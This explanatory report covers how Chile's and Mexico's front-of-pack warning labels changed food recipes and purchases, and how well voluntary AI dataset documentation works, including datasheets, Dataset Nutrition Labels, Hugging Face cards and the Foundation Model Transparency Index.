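Suppose a cereal has 29 grams of sugar and 370 calories per 100 grams. (The cereal is invented.) Under the 2016 limits it needs two octagons. Barahona and colleagues found that cereals whose makers brought them under the sugar limit lost about 8 grams of sugar per 100 grams on average, and those brought under the energy limit lost about 25 calories. If the maker of this cereal does both:

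29 − 8 = 21 grams of sugar, below the limit of 22.5

370 − 25 = 345 calories, below the limit of 350

After the recipe change, both octagons disappear, the mascot can return and schools can sell the cereal. On an American nutrition panel with a 30-gram serving, the same change would lower the sugar figure from about 9 grams to about 6. A few shoppers might notice, but the maker would gain nothing in particular by reaching 6 grams instead of 7. The Chilean limit gives the maker a definite target and a large reward for reaching it. The American trans fat line had a similar target, zero, but most lines on the panel have no such target.

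In June 2018 the limits fell to 15 grams of sugar and 300 calories. Both octagonal warnings would return unless the maker removed another 6 grams of sugar and 45 calories.

### How products changed

Many manufacturers changed their recipes. Food Processing reported that Nestlé cut the sugar and calories in Chocapic, its top-selling cereal in Chile. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, photographed packages in Santiago supermarkets before the law and again in early 2017, about seven months after it took effect. Among the best-selling products, the share over at least one of the 2016 limits fell from 51% to 44%. It fell from 52% to 42% among 1,915 products on sale both times, so manufacturers must have altered existing foods as well as launching new ones.

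The changes varied widely by food and nutrient. The share of sausages over the sodium limit fell from 74% to 27%, and the sodium in a typical sausage fell from 929 to 786 milligrams per 100 grams, just below the limit of 800. The share of milk drinks over the sugar limit fell from 32% to 2%. Sweets and savoury snacks hardly improved, and saturated fat fell in few kinds of food, perhaps because it is harder to replace.

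Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, followed the market through all three stages. They applied the final, strictest limits to every year, and found that the share of best-selling products over at least one of them fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in early 2020. Their figures for the sugar in breakfast cereals show how closely manufacturers followed the limits:

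| Year | Sugar limit per 100 g | Median cereal | Level exceeded by a quarter of cereals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | none | 22.0 g | 30.0 g |
| 2017 | 22.5 g | 19.0 g | 22.0 g |
| 2019 | 15 g | 14.0 g | 24.0 g |
| 2020 | 10 g | 9.5 g | 29.9 g |

Neither study had a control group, because the law applied to the whole country at once. The best evidence that the law caused the changes is that values clustered just under its limits. A general trend towards healthier food would be unlikely to produce 22.0, 14.0 and 9.5 grams, each just under the limit in force that year. Barahona and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual cereals. Of 27 cereals over the sugar limit in 2016, nine were under it by 2018, and six of those nine had between 20 and 22.5 grams.

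It also supports the objection that manufacturers aim for such limits and stop there. A cereal with 22 grams of sugar avoids the warning label just as one with 2 grams does. A maker whose product is far above the limit has little reason to make a partial cut, since a cereal with 30 grams gets the same octagon as one with 40. The last column of the table suggests that this happened. In 2017 the sugar level that a quarter of cereals exceeded had fallen to just under the limit, but by 2020, when the limit was 10 grams, it was back to where it had been before the law. The selection of best-selling cereals changed from year to year, which may explain part of the rebound, but the rebound would also fit with some makers giving up once the limit was too low for them to reach.

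Manufacturers can also get under a limit by substituting an ingredient the law does not count. In *Did the sweetness of beverages change*, Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues (2022) found that the drinks Chilean households bought contained less sugar than before, but manufacturers had added more low-calorie sweeteners and the drinks were just as sweet overall (Global Food Research Program). Some cereal makers made the same swap. This is mostly a success for a law meant to reduce sugar. The long-term effects are still uncertain, and the result would look worse if the sweeteners turned out to be harmful or kept children used to very sweet drinks.

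Another weakness is that researchers took the nutrient figures from packages and did not test the food. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law* puts compliance with Chilean food-label rules at around 70% to 80%. A manufacturer whose cereal is slightly over the sugar limit can avoid a warning octagon by understating the sugar content, so some of the clustering may reflect inaccurate labels rather than what is in the food.

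### What households bought

Taillie, Reyes and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of Chile’s Law of Food Labeling and Advertising*, studied the drinks that 2,383 urban households bought from 2015 to 2017. Purchases of sugary drinks were already falling before the law, so the researchers projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with actual purchases. Purchases of drinks over the law's limits were 23.7% lower than projected.

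This widely quoted figure overstates how much people changed their habits, because a family that kept buying the same fruit drink would count as having given up a sugary drink if the company cut its sugar to below the limit. The share of households buying fruit drinks over the limits fell by 43 percentage points, while the share buying those under the limits rose by 35 points. When the researchers ignored recipe changes in the first six months, the overall fall shrank to 17.4%. Calories from all drinks are a better measure because they do not depend on which drinks carry a warning. They were 7.5% below the projection, or about 7 calories per person per day.

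A later study by Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, covered food as well as drinks and continued until June 2019. During the second stage of the law, total purchases compared with the projected trend as follows:

| Bought in total | Change from trend |
|---|---|
| Sugar | −20.2% |
| Sodium | −13.8% |
| Saturated fat | −9.6% |
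| Calories | −8.3% |

Calories purchased fell by 36 per person per day, mostly from drinks. Calories from drinks fell by 24.5%, but calories from food fell by only 3.8%. The stricter limits of 2018 did not reduce total calories further than the first stage had, because households bought more products without warnings.

These percentages depend heavily on the projection. The 2024 study estimated that calories fell by 8.8% and sugar by 17.6% during the first stage. *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure*, a review of earlier research, gives only 4% and 10%. Taillie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results changed when they used a shorter period before the law to estimate the trend. Calories and sugar do seem to have fallen, but the falls could easily be half as large as the 2024 study found.

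Recipe changes account for much of the improvement. According to Chicago Booth's *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*, *Beyond Consumer Switching* (Alé-Chilet and Moshary, 2022) attributed more than half of the decline in calories from cereal purchases to people who kept buying the same cereals after the makers had reformulated them. Similarly, the model built by Barahona and colleagues estimates that consumers gained 70% more from the law than they would have if recipes and prices had stayed the same. That model assumes reformulated cereals taste the same, so the 70% figure is probably too high.

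### Separating the warning from the other measures

The warnings, the marketing restrictions and the school ban began together and applied to the same products. In the year after the law took effect, young children saw 44% fewer television advertisements for products over the limits, and adolescents saw 58% fewer. The share of products in schools that exceeded the limits fell from 90.4% to 15%. The health ministry also ran a national campaign urging people to choose foods with fewer octagons. Taillie and colleagues state that they cannot separate these effects. Reformulation cannot be attributed to the labels alone either, because a cereal maker that got under the limits could bring back its mascot and its advertising as well as remove the warnings from its package.

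Some companies began printing octagons weeks before the deadline, so for a time shops had both labelled and unlabelled stock. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* (Araya, Elberg and colleagues, 2018) used these differences in timing to partly isolate the effect of the warning. It found that the octagons reduced demand for breakfast cereals, but found no such effect for chocolates or cookies.

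Shoppers presumably already knew that chocolate was fattening. To test this explanation, Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where packages had no octagons, to estimate the calories in each Chilean cereal, then looked at sales in Chile's Walmart stores. Labelled cereals that people had wrongly thought low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones, and the loss lasted. Sales of those already known to be high in calories fell less and recovered within six months. The calorie figures had been on the back of every box, but many shoppers evidently had not used them.

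None of these studies measured whether people lost weight or became healthier. The purchase records leave out restaurant meals, so they cannot show whether people made up the missing calories elsewhere. The final stage is even harder to evaluate because civil unrest in October 2019 and then the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted food supplies soon after that stage began.

### Mexico

In October 2020 Mexico began requiring its own octagonal warnings, which replaced a front label designed by food companies. The rule, NOM-051, covers calories, sugar, saturated fat, trans fat and sodium. Products with sweeteners or caffeine must also carry separate notices advising against giving them to children (*Mexico's Experience in Building a Toolkit for Obesity and Noncommunicable Diseases Prevention*). A Mexican soft-drink maker can therefore still remove a sugar warning by switching to sweeteners, but it must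 then print the sweetener notice. Since April 2021 companies have also had to remove cartoon characters from packages that carry warnings.

Large food companies opposed the rule from the start. *Hollow Threats* (Crosbie, Carriedo and Schmidt, 2020) describes how Nestlé, Kellogg, Coca-Cola and others worked through trade associations and invoked international agreements against it. The government published the rule with few changes.

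The economy ministry, the health regulator COFEPRIS and the consumer protection agency PROFECO share enforcement. In late 2020, PROFECO officials suggested fines of $2,500 to nearly $40,000 for breaking the rule, and up to $50,000 for deceptive claims on packages. By March 2021 the agency had fined nobody. Its head told reporters that 99% of the industry had complied fully and that the remaining companies had corrected their labels when asked, according to *Implementing front-of-pack nutrition warning labels in Mexico*.

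That figure comes from an official's remark to the press, but high compliance is plausible because a missing octagon is easy to spot. An inspector, a rival or a customer can check for one in the shop by comparing the nutrition table with the limits. Catching a false figure in the table still takes a laboratory test, as in the United States.

PROFECO later became tougher. In January 2022 the Associated Press reported that it had seized about 380,000 boxes of Kellogg's cereals because they had cartoon characters on them. Kellogg challenged the rules in court. Other companies complied in a way that weakened the warning. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that Coca-Cola and Kraft Heinz were using packages with two nearly identical fronts, only one of which carried the octagons, so shops could display the side without them.

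## Datasheets and the Dataset Nutrition Label: voluntary tools and the problem of missing context

A black octagon warning of high sugar means much the same to every shopper, because too much sugar is bad for almost anyone. Datasets are harder to label, because a gap that makes a dataset unusable for one developer may not matter to another. Some designers of voluntary documentation tools asked a dataset's creators to explain it in words. The team behind the Dataset Nutrition Label started with statistics but changed its approach within about two years.

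### Datasheets for Datasets

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for even the cheapest resistor, giving the conditions in which it works properly. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. A dataset's creators would answer a list of standard questions in a document of three to five pages. The first draft had seven groups of questions:

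| Group | Examples of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the creators made the dataset and who paid for it |
| Composition | What the examples are, and which groups of people they include |
| Collection | Who gathered the data and how much they earned |
| Preprocessing | What the creators removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Distribution | Which licence, fees and restrictions apply |
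| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and announces updates |
| Legal and ethical | Whether the people in the data knew about it and consented |

Few of these answers are in the data file itself. Gebru and colleagues also wanted creators to write the answers themselves, hoping the questions would make them think about problems they might otherwise have missed.

Later versions of "Datasheets for Datasets" replaced the group of legal and ethical questions with one on uses and moved many of the old questions elsewhere. On lawyers' advice, they also dropped direct questions about legal compliance. The first draft had asked whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and a company that answered "no" would have been publishing evidence against itself. A voluntary form has to leave out questions that companies will refuse to answer, even if a law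 could require them to answer.

Gebru and colleagues wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of photographs of faces and one of film reviews, and had to mark some answers as unknown. It is much easier to record how a dataset was made at the time than years later.

They also considered why datasheets had become normal in electronics. They wrote that a hardware builder would never buy a component without one, and that a manufacturer may be liable for damage if it has not stated the limits of safe use. Datasheets therefore spread much as unravelling predicts, because buyers refused components that lacked them. AI developers, by contrast, were training models on datasets whose limits they did not know, and it is hard to trace a model's failure back to its data. By this account, the market for datasets lacked the pressure from buyers and from liability that had worked in electronics.

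Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets also have drawbacks. The details might reveal trade secrets or cause legal and public relations trouble, and an organisation might hold back an imperfect datasheet until it was complete. The work could burden small organisations more than large ones, though small organisations could also use datasheets to show that they were more open. But Gebru and colleagues thought that preparing a dataset for the public took far more work than documenting it.

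### Data Statements and Data Cards

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed Data Statements in 2018 for language datasets. A statement describes the speakers or writers in the data and the variety of language they use. As Holland and colleagues explain, this lets a developer notice when the people in the data differ from those who will use the system. If a company trains a speech recogniser on recordings of young Californians, for example, it should expect the product to work less well for elderly Scots.

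Pushkarna and colleagues proposed Data Cards in 2022. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes them as mainly covering a dataset's origin, collection, representativeness and ethical concerns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats them as documents for the teams that work with the data. Data Cards are a separate format from the similarly named dataset cards on repositories such as Hugging Face.

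### The first Dataset Nutrition Label

Holland and colleagues relied more on numbers. Their 2018 prototype had seven modules, of which only the metadata module was compulsory, and label makers could combine the others to suit the dataset.

| Module | What it shows | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File size, licence, dates, share of missing cells | High |
| Provenance | Source, contact and version history | High |
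| Variables | A description of each column | High |
| Statistics | Summary figures, such as the most common values | Low |
| Pair plots | How two chosen columns vary together | Low |
| Probabilistic model | Estimates based on artificial data | Medium |
| Ground truth correlations | Comparison with outside data, such as a census | Medium |

They tried it on Dollars for Docs, a database of payments that drug and medical device companies made to doctors and teaching hospitals from August 2013 to December 2015. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled it from federal records.

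One chart showed that recipients in California and New York received especially large totals. That could simply be because more people live there. Suppose companies pay $80 million in a state of 40 million people and $5 million in a state of 1 million. (These figures are invented.) Per person, the payments are:

$80 million ÷ 40 million = $2

$5 million ÷ 1 million = $5

The state with the larger total now has the smaller amount per person. Holland and colleagues expected a specialist to make this adjustment after reading the Label, but whether to make it depends on the question. A drug company planning its marketing budget needs each state's total, while a journalist looking for unusually generous payments needs the amount per person or, better, per doctor.

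The food panel puts a gram of fat in context by comparing it with a daily amount. The seventh module of the Dataset Nutrition Label was meant to provide similar context by comparing the data with the 2010 census. Payments were slightly higher in postal areas with more white residents and slightly lower in rural ones. A modeller could see this pattern as a reason to investigate, but its importance depended on what the model was for. Holland and colleagues also warned that a faulty reference dataset could make such comparisons useless or even harmful.

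The Label's prototype handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, far smaller than the web datasets used to train today's large models. *Symphony* (2022), which presents a rival tool for exploring data, notes that the Label's charts showed simple totals but none of the underlying examples.

### One dataset, two uses

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained to detect pneumonia on a sensible-looking dataset of X-rays. Researchers found that it had learned to recognise metal tokens on the scans. Each hospital used its own token, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the tokens helped predict the disease.

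Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals, and pneumonia appears in 800 scans from the first and 100 from the second. A health official deciding which hospital needs more lung specialists can use this dataset as it is, because the official needs to know how the hospitals differ, provided the scans are a fair sample of each hospital's patients.

For a developer training a diagnostic model, the same difference is a trap. The model could ignore the lungs altogether, predict pneumonia whenever it detects the first hospital's token, and predict healthy lungs whenever it detects the second's. It would be right about 800 scans from the first hospital and 900 from the second:

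(800 + 900) ÷ 2,000 = 0.85, or 85%

At a third hospital with a different token, this rule would be worthless, and doctors who trusted the model could miss patients with pneumonia.

Summary statistics could make the problem harder to notice. Across both hospitals, 900 of the 2,000 scans (45%) show pneumonia, so the dataset looks well balanced. The developer needs a warning that the scans carry hospital marks and that a diagnostic model may learn the marks instead of the disease. Only someone who knows both the data and the intended use can write that warning.

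### The second and third versions

The team learned much the same from people who worked with data. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman et al., 2022) reports that a single fixed label could not be relevant to everyone, because a dataset could be used in innumerable ways. People choosing a dataset usually had a particular task in mind and wanted to know about problems that affected that task. Many wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time, the expertise or a suitable tool.

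The second version, designed in 2020, therefore starts from the intended use. A reader sees an overview with nine badges, which show, for example, whether the dataset describes people and whether it has had an ethical review. The reader then picks a use and a type of prediction, and the Label displays the alerts that apply to that choice. A third screen gives written answers to questions about the dataset's origin and contents, and many of these questions come from Datasheets for Datasets.

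The colour of an alert depends on whether there is a known remedy. According to the project's guide to the Label, missing data gets a red alert because nobody can restore it, while a licence restriction gets a yellow one because users can follow the licence. Green marks information that needs no action. In the X-ray example, the developer of a diagnostic model would see the warning about hospital tokens, but the health official might not.

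These alerts depend on expert judgment. For the prototypes, the project worked with the datasets' owners and with specialists to choose the most common uses and describe their risks. A team at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped with a Label for images of skin lesions. The others covered Covid-19 figures for US states, and evictions and housing complaints in New York City.

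Chmielinski and colleagues set aside the statistical modules to concentrate on context, though they expected to bring some back. They acknowledged that nobody could foresee every use, so a Label might show no alert for a dangerous one. They also worried that someone might use a future version to make a dataset with known faults look ethical. An outside team can label a private dataset only if the owner grants access.

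The third version of the Label dates from 2022. The Data Nutrition Project, which develops the Label, says it covers intended and other known uses, how people cleaned and managed the data, any ethical or technical reviews, which groups of people the data includes, and possible risks. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* shows a Label for New York City tax bills, with separate panels for uses and for the risks of drawing conclusions from the data. It also announced a trial version of an online tool, the Label Maker, for early 2023. The tool asks a dataset's owner 51 questions and produces a Label from the answers, according to the blog post *Data Tools*.

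### How many Labels exist

The Data Nutrition Project's website doesn't say how many Labels it has made, and its published accounts name only a handful: the 2018 prototype, the 2020 group and the one for tax bills. Others may exist, since the project also offers to make certified Labels for organisations' private datasets. Even several dozen would be very few compared with the more than 2,600 datasets that OpenML, one of several public repositories, listed in 2020.

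The number is small partly because the design improved. In the 2018 version, a computer could produce the statistics with little help, but describing the columns and the data's origins took a lot of manual work. The later versions consist mostly of descriptions like these and add warnings that require specialist knowledge. A calorie count takes less work because a laboratory can measure it without knowing who will eat the food.

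The project was still active in 2023, when it worked with the United Nations' Humanitarian Data Exchange on measures of data quality and won a grant to develop an audit framework for AI in medicine. The newest publication on its website in September 2024 was from that year. It is unclear whether the project is still making Labels in 2026.

### An experiment with 23 engineers

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran one of the few experiments on whether dataset documentation changes what engineers do. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a task from a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The company wanted software that would detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The engineers were given 171 photographs and about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them, and they talked aloud as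 they worked.

Boyd had deliberately chosen a skewed set of photographs. About 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. She also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random, and ten of them read at least part of it.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. One engineer read the whole datasheet in order and jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task, but said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reaching the statement that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them.

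This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the same 11 engineers would have spoken up with or without the datasheet, chance alone would have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was already on many people's minds.

Boyd's datasheet was also unusually frank. It stated that the photographs came mostly from white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication. A company that wants others to use its dataset may be less frank, and the experiment does not show how well a vague or flattering datasheet would work.

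The interviews afterwards suggest a simpler remedy, which is for a manager to ask about ethical problems at the right moment. When Boyd asked about the limits of the data and then directly about ethics, every engineer without a datasheet named at least one problem. (The only participant who never mentioned any had a datasheet but did not open it.) Most of these engineers evidently knew about such problems but had not thought to raise them during a technical task. Asking might therefore achieve some of what a datasheet does, at least for problems as well known as bias in face recognition, but it would not have revealed where the photographs came from.

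### Why practitioners document so little

Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 of the people who have to write the documents, all practitioners at one large technology company, and asked them to answer every datasheet question about a dataset they had recently worked with. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped design datasheets.

The participants thought documentation was useful, particularly for finding datasets and introducing colleagues to them. But they documented their data haphazardly, and paid much more attention to whether the company had approved it for use than to whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. They also did not connect the documentation questions with the responsible use of AI, although that was one of the main reasons for asking them.

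Many found the questions hard to answer. They were unsure how much detail to give and had trouble imagining what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. When they did not know an answer, they usually did not ask anyone. Some worked with data that arrived continuously and could not say where one dataset ended and another began.

These 14 people all worked for one company. Heger and colleagues also warn against treating the exercise as a test of datasheets, because they gave participants the questions without the usual guidance and did not adapt them to the participants' work. But people elsewhere have similar complaints. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of their biggest challenges. In that study, the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for the teams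 building models. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites recent research finding that such documents lack a clear purpose and that organisations give people little incentive to write them.

A legal duty would give companies a reason to assign someone to document their datasets. It would not by itself help that person foresee what someone unfamiliar with the data needs to know, and it might reinforce the habit of treating documentation as something to get approved.

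The participants in Heger's study wanted software to do as much of the work as possible. This conflicts with one purpose of datasheets, which is to make creators stop and think. The work may be automated anyway, since *MetaGAI* provides a benchmark for programs that write model and data cards. Such a program can save time by collecting facts already in a paper or code repository. But if the creators never recorded why they left certain people out, the program can only omit the reason or invent one.

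### A format for each field

Gebru and colleagues expected different kinds of data to need different questions. They pointed out that even in electronics, a resistor's datasheet may run to two pages and a microcontroller's to 56, and that resistors alone have more than ten international standards. They suggested that people in each field first agree on a few critical facts about their own data. Some questions, such as who paid for the collection, would apply to every dataset.

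A field might want its own version of the datasheet. For machine translation, *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) describes a form for experts who catalogue data that other people made. These experts rarely know how the creators collected the data and cannot promise to maintain it, so the form leaves out questions that only the creators could answer. This makes it more realistic than the general datasheet, but the omitted questions may be the ones a developer most needs answered.

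Separate formats also make datasets harder to compare. *ABOUT ML* (2019), from a Partnership on AI initiative, called for consolidated guidance because researchers' templates varied so much. Specialists also keep proposing new questions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), for example, recommends adding some about a dataset's security. The FDA could limit what companies added to the nutrition panel, but no one has similar authority over datasheets.

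*TEDI* (2025) tries to make datasets comparable again by turning documentation into 143 narrow questions with consistent, checkable answers. It applies these questions to more than 100 datasets, most of which combine different types of material, such as images and sound, and concludes that many widely used ones fall short of minimum ethical standards. However, narrow questions leave less room for the kind of explanation that would have helped with the X-rays.

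A sensible compromise is a short set of common questions with additions for each field. The September 2025 draft standard that *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses for comparison has roughly this structure, with a general template for datasets and appendices that extend it. A law could require the common questions and leave the additions to specialists, who are more likely to know, for example, that X-rays carry hospital tokens.

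### The designers on regulation

The researchers who proposed these tools did not present them as a substitute for law. Holland and colleagues hoped the Label would lead people to expect an explanation with every dataset, but they also planned to consider how regulation could support a common standard. Bender and Friedman wanted Data Statements to be required in academic papers and system documentation, which journals and conferences could arrange without legislation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends that organisations prevent anyone from adding a training dataset to the official register without a datasheet.

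The Data Nutrition Project has since become more involved in public policy. In 2022 it contributed to a comment to the FTC on a proposed commercial surveillance rule and took part in a European Commission programme on dataset standards. Its publications include the CLeAR Documentation Framework, a 2024 report from the Harvard Kennedy School, which argues that documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Comparability is hard to reconcile with a Label whose warnings change with the intended use.

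Gebru and colleagues were the most explicit about the need for law. They compared AI with the car industry. The United States required cars to have seat belts from 1968, but most motorists were reluctant to wear them until safety campaigns encouraged it. They thought AI would probably need both laws, especially where the stakes were high, and campaigns to encourage good practice.

The account of car safety in "Datasheets for Datasets" also contains a warning about compulsory standards. Crash-test dummies became part of American safety rules in 1973, but almost all had the proportions of a typical man. Regulators did not require female dummies in frontal crash tests until 2011. A study of cars made between 1998 and 2008 found that women wearing seat belts were 47% more likely than men to suffer serious injury in similar accidents.

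## How often voluntary documentation is completed: repositories, conferences and large developers

Anyone can count the documentation on a public repository, unlike the datasheets a company keeps private. The largest counts come from Hugging Face, where each dataset or model can have a documentation page called a card. The site offers a template with suggested headings but does not require its use.

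### Dataset cards and model cards

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 58% had a dataset card file, but almost half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text.

Coverage looks much better when datasets are weighted by use. The 30.9% with cards accounted for 95% of downloads, and 82 datasets accounted for 80%. Many of the others were probably tests or copies that hardly anyone needed to understand. The American food market similarly included many small firms' products that few people ate.

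The popular datasets also had more complete cards. Yang and colleagues called a card complete if it had some content in all five sections of the template. By that standard, 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets were complete, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads.

A card can meet this standard with only a sentence under each heading. In the top 100 cards, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for the description of the dataset and 33.6% for its structure. Five people also rated 150 randomly chosen cards out of 5. The cards averaged 2.92 for describing the dataset, but only 1.21 for explaining how the creators had processed it and 1.14 for guidance on using it.

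Models had cards somewhat more often. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, which is 42.8%. The paper gives that percentage in a caption, but its text gives 44.2%, a figure that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) repeat in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

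Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the training section often left out the data. Only 32.7% of these sections described it, while others covered matters such as software settings. The share of all models with a training section that described the data was therefore:

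0.428 × 0.743 × 0.327 = 0.104, or about 10%

Some cards may have described their data under another heading, so the true share is probably higher.

Software had written most of the few environmental sections. About 85% matched the template of two Hugging Face tools that build a model and draft part of its card. The share of cards with a training or environmental section was rising, but the shares for the other sections were falling.

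A card can also be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collaboration led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. As a result, a developer may build a commercial product on data whose creators allowed only research. Longpre and colleagues report that developers often use datasets for the later stages of training in ways that the licences do not permit.

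### Newer counts

Hugging Face has grown since those studies, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 of its datasets, 23 times as many as Yang and colleagues had. All of them had a creation date, which the site records automatically, but only 12.9% had a label for the intended task and 10.2% had one for language. Some image collections have no language to declare, but that can hardly explain why about nine in ten datasets lacked a language label.

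*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics and about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. In 2022, 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section. The increase might reflect real progress, but 100 cards covering a range of model types are a poor guide to a site with well over a million models, most of them obscure.

None of these counts repeats the 2023 measure, so they cannot show whether the 30.9% has risen or fallen, but they suggest that the same topics are still missing. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that dataset cards were much fuller than model cards but contained little on privacy, legal questions and limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) checked machine-readable lists of what went into each model. These lists nearly always included names and other basic details,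 but the datasets used and the model's limitations were among the main gaps.

### Requirements without a law

A repository could refuse to publish a dataset without a card. Many datasets on Hugging Face have no card, so it evidently has no such rule, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites research that criticised the lack of enforcement there. The rule would be easy to apply, but uploaders could easily satisfy it with a few empty phrases.

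Academic conferences have more power over authors, because researchers need to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. It asked authors to document their data and recommended formats that included datasheets and the Dataset Nutrition Label. In 2025 it required a description of each new dataset in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The organisers could reject non-compliant papers without review.

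Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts facts about a dataset into named fields that software can read. A developer could search thousands of datasets for those with a suitable licence without opening each card. The core fields include the dataset's name, description and creator. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for how people collected the data, what is missing and which uses are suitable. Repositories such as Hugging Face can generate most of the core fields automatically, but not information such as why a researcher left certain people out of a study.

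*CroissantMiner* (2026) shows how much of this information researchers already put in their papers. It checked 602 papers about datasets for 30 Croissant fields and found that the average paper contained 64% of them:

| Information | Share of papers that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, description, creator | over 99% |
| Suitable uses, limitations | over 90% |
| When the data was collected | under 25% |
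| What data is missing | under 25% |

These researchers discussed limitations far more often than the people who write model cards on Hugging Face. A likely reason is peer review, which model cards don't go through, as Liang and colleagues point out. A reviewer who notices that a paper doesn't discuss its limitations can ask for that discussion before accepting it.

It is less clear whether the NeurIPS rule increased completion. *CroissantMiner* measured what was in the papers, not what authors entered in their Croissant files, and many good papers discussed limitations before the format existed. The rule must have raised the number of Croissant files among submissions, since authors risked rejection without one, but a file can meet the requirement even if the fields that are harder to fill in contain very little information.

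The rule also requires documentation only from researchers who submit a new dataset to the conference for credit, so it doesn't cover companies that train models on private data and never submit that data for review. Most food companies could similarly avoid the 1973 rule on nutrition panels by making no nutrition claims.

Business customers could apply similar pressure by refusing to buy undocumented data. To judge whether data is documented, they could use the provenance standard that the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published in 2024. The standard lists metadata fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. IBM, a member of the alliance, tested it and reported that it sped up the company's approval of data for training. That report covers only IBM's own process and doesn't show how many data suppliers use the standard.

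### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores data

The companies that make the best-known models mostly train them on data they do not publish, so there are no dataset cards to count. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, instead scores what companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that can be adapted to many tasks, much like what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model.)

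The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers score every company separately and settle their disagreements, and the company can then contest the result. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, ten indicators covered data, including its size, its sources, its licences and whether it contained copyrighted material or personal information. A company that disclosed only the size and the sources would score:

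2 ÷ 10 = 0.20, or 20%

The average data score was the same in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The highest was 60%, for the open research project behind the model BLOOMZ, and four companies scored zero.

| Edition | Developers | Who compiled the reports | Average score on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers, from public information | 20% |
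| May 2024 | 14 | The developers | 34% |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers; researchers for the other six | 31% on acquiring data, 15% on its properties |

The 2024 edition used the same indicators, but the rise to 34% is hard to interpret. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to fill in their own reports, so developers could disclose facts they had never published. Five of the 19 developers they approached did not take part. The scores may have risen because companies disclosed more, because the researchers no longer had to search for the information, or because the more secretive companies did not participate.

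Comparing only the eight developers in both editions removes the last of these problems. Their data scores rose by an average of 11 points, but almost all of the increase came from two developers. AI21 Labs gained 60 points, and Hugging Face and its partners gained 40, partly because the researchers scored a different model from a different project. Anthropic gained 10, Google lost 20, and the scores for Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI did not change.

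The average score for letting outsiders search or download the training data fell from 20% to 7%. Only one of the 14 developers, Hugging Face with its partners, earned any points for access. It earned both available points, as well as every point for the resources used to build a model.

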